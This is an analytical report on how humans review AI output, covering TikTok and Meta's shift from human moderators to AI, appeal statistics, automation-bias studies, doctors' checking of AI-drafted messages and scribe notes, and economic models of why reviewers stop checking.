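midian182, in *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators, replaces them with AI*, an article on the technology site TechSpot, covers the cuts TikTok made in 2025. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) expected about 300 people in the London trust and safety department to be affected. In Berlin, TikTok planned to close the whole department and replace around 150 employees with AI, and workers held a one-day strike in July. TikTok described the London cuts as part of a reorganization that would concentrate work in hubs such as Lisbon and Dublin and make more use of language models. In July 2026 it announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin too, according to RMIT.

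John Chadfield of the CWU said of TikTok's managers that "their goal is to have it all done by AI". The union also accused TikTok of union-busting because the company announced the London cuts a week before staff were due to vote on unionization. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton (2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*) that moderators protect the public from what the software misses.

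TikTok responded in 2025 that AI identified and removed over 85% of the content the company took down for breaking its rules. Elton reports that by the second quarter of 2026, automated detection accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos TikTok removed.

These percentages are the company's own, and they don't answer the union's objection. They show what share of removals involve AI, but not how many of those removals were correct, and they leave out harmful videos that were never removed. With fewer moderators removing videos, AI's share would rise even if the software never improved.

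Not all of the job losses are due to AI. Dan Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that cuts in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers while the platforms invested in AI and moved some of the work elsewhere.

### What the European reports contain

The DSA requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation and to file a statement of reasons for each action that affects a user, such as a removal. When a platform wrongly leaves a post up, it usually has no such action to record.

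The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell 41% in two years, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*) to 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Social Media Today), although the 2026 figure was 64 higher than half a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review.

The companies also publish figures on how often they are right.

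| Company and measure | Period | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, accuracy of its moderation systems | First half of 2025 | 99.2% |
| TikTok, automated decisions "confirmed as correct" | Second half of 2025 | 97.6% |
| Meta, correct removals on Facebook | Third quarter of 2025 | Over 90% |
| Meta, correct removals on Instagram | Third quarter of 2025 | Over 87% |
| Meta, correct removals on Facebook | End of first half of 2026 | About 91% |
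| Meta, correct removals on Instagram | End of first half of 2026 | About 92% |

TikTok (2025) reported an error rate of 0.8%, and Social Media Today reported 2.4% for TikTok. The rate may have tripled, or TikTok may only have changed what it counts, since the two sources describe the rate differently. An error rate of 2.4% would mean more than 2 million wrong automated removals in the first half of 2026.

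Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines enforcement precision as the percentage of removals that were correct. By this measure, about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reports these mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content posted, which makes the error rate look much lower. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

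The latest rates in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) suggest that removals did not become less accurate as AI took over more decisions. But accuracy can also rise if a platform removes only the clearest cases. Meta moved in this direction in January 2025, when it began to rely more on users to report less severe violations, as Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains.

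Meta uses prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts, to measure what it leaves up. From the end of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to its language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. Both explanations are plausible, but the only evidence for them is Meta's own statements.

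Measured prevalence also depends on who labels the samples. Meta attributed earlier increases largely to better reviewer training and changed review procedures, which altered how reviewers labelled the same kinds of content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI will now help with this measurement. If the AI that measures prevalence misses the same violations as the AI that removes posts, the reported prevalence will be too low.

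The same document reports that a bug very briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. A software fault can affect a whole platform until someone notices it, rather than only the posts reviewed by one moderator who misunderstands a rule.

### Why appeals miss most kinds of error

Appeals provide some evidence beyond the companies' own audits. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems since the DSA came into force, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Some users then went to independent dispute bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

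Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole. People are more likely to appeal if they think they are right, and only the most determined go on to an outside body. The figures also combine decisions by AI and by people, so they can't show which makes more mistakes.

An invented example shows how different the rates can be. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, which is close to Meta's reported error rate. One in five users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, compared with one in twenty of the other users, and every appeal is decided correctly.

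| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Posts restored | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The platform reverses 31% of appealed decisions but only 2% of all removals, while the true error rate is 10%. It doesn't detect the 80 errors that nobody contests. If a more cumbersome process halved the number of appeals in each group, the platform would restore only 10 posts and might appear to have become more accurate.

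The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the Digital Services Act, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Engadget reports that many users feel their appeals rarely reach a person.

Posts that a platform wrongly leaves up are even harder to count this way. A person who posts a scam has no reason to complain that it is still online, so someone else has to recognize it, report it and then contest the platform's refusal to act. Some people do contest such refusals. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases, and it hears complaints about posts left up as well as posts removed. But hate speech in a closed group whose members all approve of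 it may never lead to a complaint.

The number of restored posts is also an imprecise measure of errors. Meta sometimes restores posts because circumstances have changed, and it restores some without an appeal, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. To measure both wrongful removals and missed violations, a platform needs people to judge a random sample that includes posts nobody flagged. The sample must be large because violations are rare.

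### What happens when people see the AI's label first

A moderator who handles an appeal knows what the AI decided, and someone who labels a test set may know too. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence here on how this knowledge affects people, but its 2,784 participants were online crowdworkers reading tables of greenhouse gas emissions, not moderators reading posts. For each of ten tables, participants saw a figure "according to the AI" and decided whether it was correct. The researchers had written all the figures. They scored participants' answers on only the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

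Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other half did, so they caught fewer errors but also raised fewer false objections. Beck and colleagues emphasize the missed errors, but this group's overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared in the researchers' statistical model.

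A platform that required moderators to justify every reversal might see the same pattern. Its accuracy figures would probably improve, because most AI decisions are correct and moderators would wrongly reverse fewer of them. But more people whose posts the AI had wrongly removed would lose their appeals.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the task's rules. Only 21% accepted one correct figure that was hard to verify. This matters for moderators because AI leaves them with the cases where the rules are hardest to apply.

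People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. A small bonus for the top performers made no clear difference, and it didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Every participant saw an AI figure, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without one.

Beck and colleagues also note that researchers often treat agreement between labellers as a sign of quality, but two people who saw the same wrong AI label may agree because both followed it. A platform that wants to find its AI's mistakes should therefore hide the AI's decisions from the people who label the test set.

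### Less disturbing material, but for whom?

The strongest reason to welcome the change is that moderation can harm the people who do it. If AI removes a graphic video without human review, no moderator has to watch it. According to RMIT, moderators have reported seeing beheadings, child sexual abuse and self-harm. At one consultancy, 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta lets reviewers blur images and remove the colour, but a recent Australian study raised doubts about how well this works.

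Total exposure should therefore fall, but a remaining moderator's exposure may not. Suppose a moderator checks 400 posts a shift, 100 of which break the rules. If AI takes half of the 300 harmless posts out of the queue, the share that breaks the rules rises from 25% to 40%, and a moderator who still checks 400 posts sees 160 violations. AI also removes many of the violations, so the share could rise or fall. But people at Meta will still handle reports to law enforcement, which are likely to involve some of the worst material. None of the companies' figures here measure what a remaining moderator sees in a day.

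Workers who lose their jobs no longer have to view the material, but they also lose their income. Meta's cuts threatened more than a thousand jobs in Dublin in 2026, 720 of them at a contractor that provides moderation and AI training. More than 1,000 Kenyan workers who labelled data for AI lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract in February. Moderators' past decisions helped train the models that are replacing them. RMIT argues that the companies that benefit owe the remaining workers proper support, perhaps by bringing more of the jobs in-house.

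Platforms that cut moderators may also lose knowledge of local slang, politics and conflicts. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the digital rights group APC, warns that weaker safety teams can put people in danger where online abuse leads to violence. Its evidence includes the rise in hate speech on X after Elon Musk cut much of the site's safety staff in 2022. But X also reinstated suspended accounts and changed its approach to moderation, so the loss of staff may explain only part of the rise.

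Human moderation was already thin in many languages. In 2024, TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish, two of the EU's official languages, according to Kroet. Meta says its new AI covers languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. For people whose language had no moderators, even mediocre AI could be an improvement. But Meta has not published error rates by language, so outsiders can't tell how accurately the AI judges posts in each one. To measure those rates, Meta would need people who speak each language and know what phrases mean locally, including in places where it is now cutting contractors.

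## Office and clinical staff who edit AI drafts

Someone who edits an AI draft can change any word, while a moderator who checks an AI decision can usually only confirm or reverse it. The editor can therefore spoil a good draft as well as let a bad one through. *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes this kind of editing at the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Junior lawyers there used to spend days researching and writing memos for senior colleagues. Now AI writes the drafts, and the junior lawyers check the facts and citations and edit the text.

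### Better models, but no better work

Merali tested whether professionals produce better work with a better AI model. The experiment included over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did tasks from their own profession that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly gave them one of 13 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or no AI. Experts with more than five years' experience in the field graded the results from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 per task, and a grade of at least 5 doubled their pay.

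Merali also had the experts grade answers that the models produced without human help. This comparison covers only the five tasks that needed no outside documents or software, such as choosing a steel supplier or planning a response to a viral complaint about a skin cream. These grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. The best models averaged more than 6.

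People without AI averaged 3.52 on these tasks and people with AI averaged 4.34, but which model they had made no measurable difference. Their submitted work averaged about 4.3 both with weak models, which scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and with the strongest models, which scored about 5 to 6 alone.

The finding of "no measurable difference" doesn't rule out a modest one, because the estimate uses only 167 tasks spread over many models. Based on Merali's figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.33 points per tenfold increase in computing power to a rise of about 0.27. The quality of people's work could therefore have improved about half as fast as the quality of the models' own answers. An effect as large as the one in Merali's translation trial (0.18 standard deviations) would be about 0.3 points here, just outside the interval.

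When Merali used the models' release dates instead of computing power, quality on these tasks rose by about 0.4 points a year. But that calculation treats people without AI as if they had the oldest model, so much or all of the rise could come from the benefit of having any AI at all.

The experiment also changed after Merali registered it. The registration lists the grade as a main outcome, but Merali had planned for five professions and sixteen models, and the public part of the registration doesn't include a comparison with the models' own answers.

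### Did people spoil good drafts?

Merali's explanation is that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they could write themselves, and that they make better drafts worse, bringing them closer to their own level. The grades fit this explanation, and consultants who can't tell that a paragraph is excellent have no reason to leave it unchanged.

Merali also suggests that people stop once their work seems good enough. The bonus was the same for a 5 as for a 7, so nobody had a financial reason to aim higher than 5. But the average was below 5, and many people with the best models could have doubled their pay by submitting the model's answer unchanged, so reaching the bonus probably wasn't why they stopped.

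Another possibility is that many participants never edited a complete AI draft. They could use the chatbot as they liked, and on average they rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5. Someone who asks a chatbot two questions and then writes the memo alone will get a grade close to their usual one, so participants may have used too little of the AI's output rather than made it worse. Merali does not report how much of the AI's text ended up in the submissions, so the claim that people "actively degrade" good output is stronger than the evidence.

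The grading could also have missed what people added. A consultant who removes a confident claim because there is no evidence for it makes the memo more reliable, but a grader may only notice that the memo contains less. This explanation is less convincing for Merali's five tasks, because the instructions contained everything people needed and some tasks had a right answer, such as one that asked for confidence intervals for the sales rates of four versions of a checkout page. It could matter a lot in ordinary office work, where people know things the AI doesn't, for example about a client.

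The comparison also leaves out the task that most resembled a reviewer's job. In that task, managers received a report on Greece's economy from a junior analyst who had probably used AI. Many of its figures seemed wrong, and the managers had to correct them using two documents from the International Monetary Fund. Merali did not grade any AI-only answers to this task, so it is unclear whether the managers did better or worse than AI alone would have.

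Other studies found mixed effects from editing good drafts. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people made an average of 300 small edits to each scientific abstract. After editing, the AI-written abstracts scored better for economy and worse for "agency", and no other measure changed significantly. The editors mainly improved the weakest passages. Their edits took a lot of work and brought little gain, but did not clearly damage the abstracts.

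Kahn describes a study of medical diagnosis in which review helped. The diagnoses were best when ChatGPT made one first and a doctor who could see it gave a second opinion. ChatGPT alone came second. Kahn also mentions advertisements written by people that became less effective after AI edited them, but this is not evidence about human reviewers.

### Wrong replies that doctors sent to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite failure, letting bad drafts through. They asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

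- One had a typo in the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 doctors in the study missed, on average, two-thirds of the errors in AI drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one doctor corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the drafts with errors unedited.

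These figures imply that, for each wrong draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the text but left the error in. They may have added a greeting or softened a sentence. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked drafts would overestimate how carefully its doctors review them.

After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts made the doctors less vigilant, much as automation bias leads radiologists to overlook cancers that the software hasn't marked. But the doctors did not write any replies without AI for comparison, and some might have missed the signs of a blood clot in the patient's message even without a draft. Doctors may also read more carefully when a real patient depends on the reply, which was not the case here.

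Doctors in real clinics seem much less willing to send what the AI writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few doctors in live pilots used the drafts, and that those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. This makes the simulation's results look less alarming, because a doctor who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors. But low use doesn't show that doctors catch errors in the drafts they do use. Some may ignore a draft because it is too long, or because they can type a short reply faster than they can read it.

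Ignoring a draft also takes time if the doctor reads it first. The New York system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. The scoping review found inconsistent time savings, although many doctors felt the drafts reduced their workload. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much larger study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care doctors, and also warns that errors in drafts can slow doctors down.

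### Errors in AI-written medical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. The doctor was there, so checking the draft should be easier than checking an AI-drafted reply to a patient they may not have seen for months.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, assessed 356 AI-drafted notes from their own consultations in the summer of 2024. Of these drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, and 11.5% contained invented information. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan.

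Doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words, according to data from the software's vendor. This is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since 68% of the assessed drafts had no problems. Doctors apparently edited many notes that contained no error, perhaps to suit their style. The average change ranged from 1.9% of the words for one doctor to 69.3% for another, but a doctor who changes 2% of the words may still have fixed the only important error. Taylor and colleagues assessed the drafts but not the signed notes, so they can't say how many errors remained after editing.

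Doctors can also report only the errors they notice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *One note in three* by comparing notes with transcripts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial AI scribes. One AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute each suspected error. In 31.3% of the notes, there was at least one error that the panel did not refute. A doctor on the research team agreed that 20 of 21 sampled findings were errors, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 findings in another sample.

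Two of the three scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In one case, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer lenient instead of strict instructions, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error. The figure also includes identities and dates that the scribes invented. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have supplied these details in a hospital. Excluding the invented details lowers the figure to 24.8%.

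Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor in which reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of the notes doctors wrote about the same visits. None of these studies makes the fairer comparison, between the number of errors left in an AI note after a doctor has edited it and the number in a note the doctor wrote alone.

Some of the AI scribes' mistakes are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). An invented examination is much harder to spot because it looks like the examination section of any other note. If the scribe leaves something out, the doctor has to remember it to notice the omission, as with the missing "no" in the machine translation.

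### When the sender leaves the checking to someone else

A doctor who signs a note knows that checking it is their job, but office workers often pass AI drafts to colleagues without making clear whether anyone has checked them. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, researchers asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. In free-text answers, 63.6% of the roughly 990 people who responded said that the sender should read and verify the work first, and 21.8% said that senders should understand the work well enough to explain it.

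The question was open-ended, so the percentages show how many people thought to mention each point. More would probably agree if asked directly. The answers also come from a single technology company where AI is already routine.

The study also cites a survey of US desk workers on "workslop", low-quality AI work that people pass on to colleagues. In that survey, 38% had received some, and those workers estimated they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. That comes to about 129 hours a month for every 100 workers. This rough figure is based on people's own estimates and doesn't include the time the senders saved.

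Sending an AI draft without checking it can waste time even if the recipients are just as good at checking as the sender. If a sender could check a document in 10 minutes but leaves it to six colleagues who each take 10 minutes, the company spends an hour to save 10 minutes. The recipients will probably also need longer than the sender, because they don't know what the sender asked the AI or which sources it used. The document goes unchecked if each recipient assumes that someone else has checked it.

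Some respondents wanted senders to say what they had checked and what was still uncertain, which would let recipients concentrate on the uncertain parts. But the study cites research in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less and seemed less competent to others, which gives senders a reason not to disclose it. About 5% of respondents thought that not using AI was the real lapse or saw no need for special disclosure.

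Running a document through AI again doesn't necessarily satisfy colleagues. One respondent complained about people who skip reviewing code and send back a generic AI review, "which I could have done myself". Another said a colleague used AI to summarize a document the respondent had written, then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct.

### When review improves a draft

Editing improves a set of drafts if it removes more errors than it adds. Let $w$ be the share of drafts that are wrong, $H$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $s$ the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. If all errors are equally serious, review reduces their number when

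$$w \times H > (1 - w) \times s$$

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Suppose someone editing 1,000 drafts catches errors and objects to correct drafts at these realistic rates. Suppose they also correct every error they catch and spoil every correct draft they object to.

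| Wrong drafts before review | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong drafts after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 132 | 70 | 238 |
| 100 | 44 | 90 | 146 |
| 20 | 9 | 98 | 109 |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row, but review helps only when the error rate is above about 18.5%. Below that, review does more harm than good because there are fewer errors to remove and more correct drafts to spoil. Merali's results look similar, with people improving on the output of weak models but falling short of strong ones. So a company that found editing worthwhile with one model can't assume it will be with the next.

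But most unnecessary edits don't make a correct draft wrong. If only one in ten of the reviewer's objections to correct drafts introduces an error, the break-even point falls to about 2.2%. With 100 wrong drafts, the reviewer would then remove 44 errors and add 9, leaving 65.

Reviewers may correct fewer errors than expected when they are given only the drafts most likely to be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers selected 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI got 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

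Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A doctor who catches one overlooked blood clot and adds several clumsy sentences still does useful work. In Taylor and colleagues' study, about 53 of every 1,000 draft notes contained a potentially serious error. If doctors corrected only a third of these, as in the simulation with patient messages, they would remove about 18. To cancel this benefit, they would have to introduce a serious error into about one in fifty of the other notes, which seems unlikely for doctors who were present at the visit.

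## Why checking turns into routine approval

Doctors in a simulation sent patients wrong advice, post-editors left about half of the major errors uncorrected, and programmers approved twice as many pull requests without comment after their company set out to double its output. Most of these people were experienced, and many cared about the result. Comparing the conditions they worked in helps explain why they let so much through.

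### How the cases differ

The error rates in the table come from Eisemann and colleagues for breast screening, Meta for moderation, and Taylor and colleagues for medical notes. The post-editing time is calculated from translators' usual daily output. "No figure" means the studies of that job did not measure it.

| Work | AI errors | Time per item | Cost of a miss | How the reviewer learns of a miss | Who pays for the reviewer's time |
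|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Cancer in at least 1 of 4,300 images tagged normal | 16 to 99 seconds | A later cancer diagnosis | Through symptoms or the next screening, months or years later | The screening programme |
| Colonoscopy | No figure | 8 to 9 minutes of inspection | A growth that may become cancer | Years later, if ever | The clinic |
| Post-editing | Frequent in difficult texts | 2 to 3 minutes a sentence | Anything from clumsy wording to a reversed medical finding | Through a complaint, if the client notices | The translator, if the rate is per word |
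| Code review | No figure | No figure | Anything from a quick repair to a broken product | Through a bug report, which may go to the author instead | The employer, or nobody in volunteer projects |
| Content moderation | 8% to 9% of removals | No figure | A silenced user, or a harmful post left online | Through an appeal, if someone files one | The platform or its contractor |
| AI-drafted medical notes | A potentially serious error in 1 of 19 | No figure | Harm to a patient | When something goes wrong and someone traces it to the note | The clinic |

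The person harmed by a missed error is rarely the one who spends time checking for it. A translator paid by the word loses income with every extra minute spent on a sentence, while whoever relies on the translation bears the risk. Volunteer maintainers come closest to bearing both burdens, since they often have to repair the code they accept.

Feedback is slow or unreliable in every row, and reviewers get more of it for wrong objections than for missed errors. A programmer who objects to correct code will usually hear about it from the author within a day or so, but one who approves a bug may never find out. Reviewers who learn only from this feedback could easily conclude that they object too much.

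### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

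People miss rare targets partly because, after dozens of pictures without a target, they start to answer "no" before they have searched long enough to find a typical one. They also demand stronger evidence before they say "yes", which is sensible when nearly everything is harmless. Some misses are just hasty mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the higher miss rate for rare targets largely disappeared when volunteers could take back their last answer.

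Haste is a less convincing explanation for what experts miss at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

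Reviewers perform worse when errors are rare, but the final result isn't necessarily worse. The figures below apply the error rates from the luggage-style experiment to 1,000 items.

| Items with an error | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 35 |
| 100 | 84 | 16 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |

As the AI improves, fewer errors get through, even though the reviewer misses a larger share of them. But checking 1,000 items now turns up 7 errors instead of 84, so finding each one takes about twelve times as much work. This tempts the reviewer to check less, and a reviewer who checks less will miss even more.

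The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for rare failures. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm could detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

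Reviewers of AI output have more to do than someone watching a dial, because they decide on every item, so another of Bainbridge's arguments applies to them more directly. If a company automates a decision because a computer makes it faster or better than a person, the person can't properly check it at the computer's speed, and may not know whether to trust the computer's answer or their own when the two differ.

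The rarity of errors can't fully explain why reviewers miss them, though. In the simulation with patient messages, 4 of the 18 drafts were wrong, and doctors still missed two-thirds of the errors.

### When checking doesn't pay

People may also stop checking because it isn't worth their while. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who makes two choices, each a number between 0 and 1. The first, $d$, is the probability of handing a task to the AI. The second, $s$, is how much effort the worker puts into checking the AI's answer. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The other variables are:

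- $p_w$ and $p_a$, the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right
- $\phi(s)$, the share of the AI's errors that the worker notices at effort $s$, in other words the catch rate
- $C_w$, $C_a$ and $C_v(s)$, the costs of doing the task by hand, running the AI and checking its answer
- $b_W$ and $\ell_W$, what the worker gains from a correct result and loses from a wrong one

The chance of a correct result is

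$$p(d,s) = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

The three terms cover tasks that the worker does correctly by hand, tasks that the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker notices and then corrects. The cost to the worker is

$$\text{cost}(d,s) = (1-d)\,C_w + d\,\big(C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w\big)$$

and the worker chooses $d$ and $s$ to maximize

$$U_W = b_W\,p - \ell_W\,(1-p) - \text{cost}$$

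In Huang and colleagues' main numerical example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one, and running the AI deducts nothing. Suppose this worker would catch only one in six of the AI's errors even with a full check, which deducts 1 point. The table shows the worker's average net score per task under two slightly different deductions for doing the task by hand.

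| | Doing it by hand costs 1.3 | Doing it by hand costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | **3.2** | 3.0 |
| AI, no check | 3.1 | **3.1** |
| AI, full check | 2.6 | 2.6 |

A lighter check isn't worthwhile for the worker either. When the task becomes slightly more tedious, the worker switches directly from doing everything by hand to passing on everything unread. The worker doesn't hand over only some tasks, because if handing over one is worth 0.1 points, so is handing over each of the others. The share of correct results falls from 75% to 65%. The worker gains 0.1 points per task, but the employer loses more than 2 points, because in the example it has more at stake and bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort.

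A better AI can cause the same switch. If the AI were right 70% of the time, passing on its answers unread would be worth 3.8 points, so the worker in the left column would also stop working by hand. Results would then be correct 70% of the time instead of 75%.

Most reviewers in the table of jobs receive AI output without choosing to, so their only choice is how hard to check it. In Huang and colleagues' main model, checking effort falls gradually to zero as checks become less worthwhile. But many real checks can't shrink gradually, because the reviewer has to open the patient's record or read the source text before finding anything.

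Suppose the only useful check takes 0.5 points from the reviewer and catches half of the AI's errors. If the stakes are the same and redoing the task takes 1.5 points, each error caught is worth 9 points to the reviewer. When 12% of items are wrong, a check is worth 0.54 points on average, so the reviewer does best by checking every item. At 11%, a check is worth just under 0.5 points, so the reviewer does best by checking none. The employer would want the checks to continue until the error rate fell to about 1.6%, so between 11% and 1.6% the reviewer skips checks that would benefit the employer.

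The reviewer in this example is unbiased and knows exactly how often the AI is wrong. If people had stopped checking for this reason, warning them about automation bias wouldn't change their behaviour.

The model shows that this could happen but doesn't show how often it does. Real reviewers rarely know how often the AI is wrong or what share of its errors they catch, and many take pride in careful work, which would make a wrong result worse for them. A small bonus also made no clear difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, although it may have been too small to matter.

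Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data using one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts' diagnoses in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, and took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. The clinician's two results differ by only two cases, so they are weak evidence that the clinician traded accuracy for speed. The calculation also assumes that the model is right, so it can't test the model.

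### More drafts, the same hours

Even reviewers with every reason to check carefully can run out of time. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang report hearing at a panel with people from industry that someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, sometimes on a subject they know little about. An expert then needs hours to read and correct it. Tate and Yang say that authors used to do about 80% of the work on such a document and reviewers 20%, and that these shares have roughly swapped.

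Reviewers' workload grows when writers use the time AI saves them to produce more reports. If a report used to take 8 hours to write and 2 to review, and now takes half an hour to write but still takes 2 hours to review, the reviewer's share of the total time rises from 20% to 80% without adding to the reviewer's hours. But in 8 hours the writer can now produce 16 reports, which would take 32 hours to review.

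Managers can make the shortage worse by cutting staff. One senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the company wanted to shrink its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". Tate and Yang warn that experts who burn out and leave may be replaced by junior colleagues who trust the AI more and sign off faster. Their article draws on conversations, not measurements, but the records of the software company with the doubling target show the same pattern.

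Reviewers may approve output routinely because they lack time or because they lack incentive to check it, and a log of approvals may not show which. Paying them for each error they find would help if they lack incentive, but would do little for someone already working as hard as they can.

### Polish without care

Reviewers never read everything equally closely, and they used to save time by judging how much care the author had taken. A report with a clear structure, consistent figures and no typos had probably taken someone days, and someone who spent that long had usually checked the facts too. Fahn and Li argue that polish is no longer a reliable sign of care, because anyone can now use AI to produce a fluent, well-formatted document whose claims may be wrong.

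Suppose half of all reports are carefully researched. Before AI, 90% of the careful reports looked polished, compared with 20% of the careless ones, so a reviewer who saw a polished report could be 82% sure that it was careful. If AI makes 95% of both kinds look polished, that figure falls to 50%, the same as before the reviewer opened the report. Reviewers who keep skimming polished reports will approve many more careless ones, even though they are no lazier than before.

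Fahn and Li give the example of a 237-page report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the government. It appeared to contain AI-generated errors, including citations of papers that don't exist and a misattributed legal quotation. In October 2025, the firm agreed to refund part of its fee.

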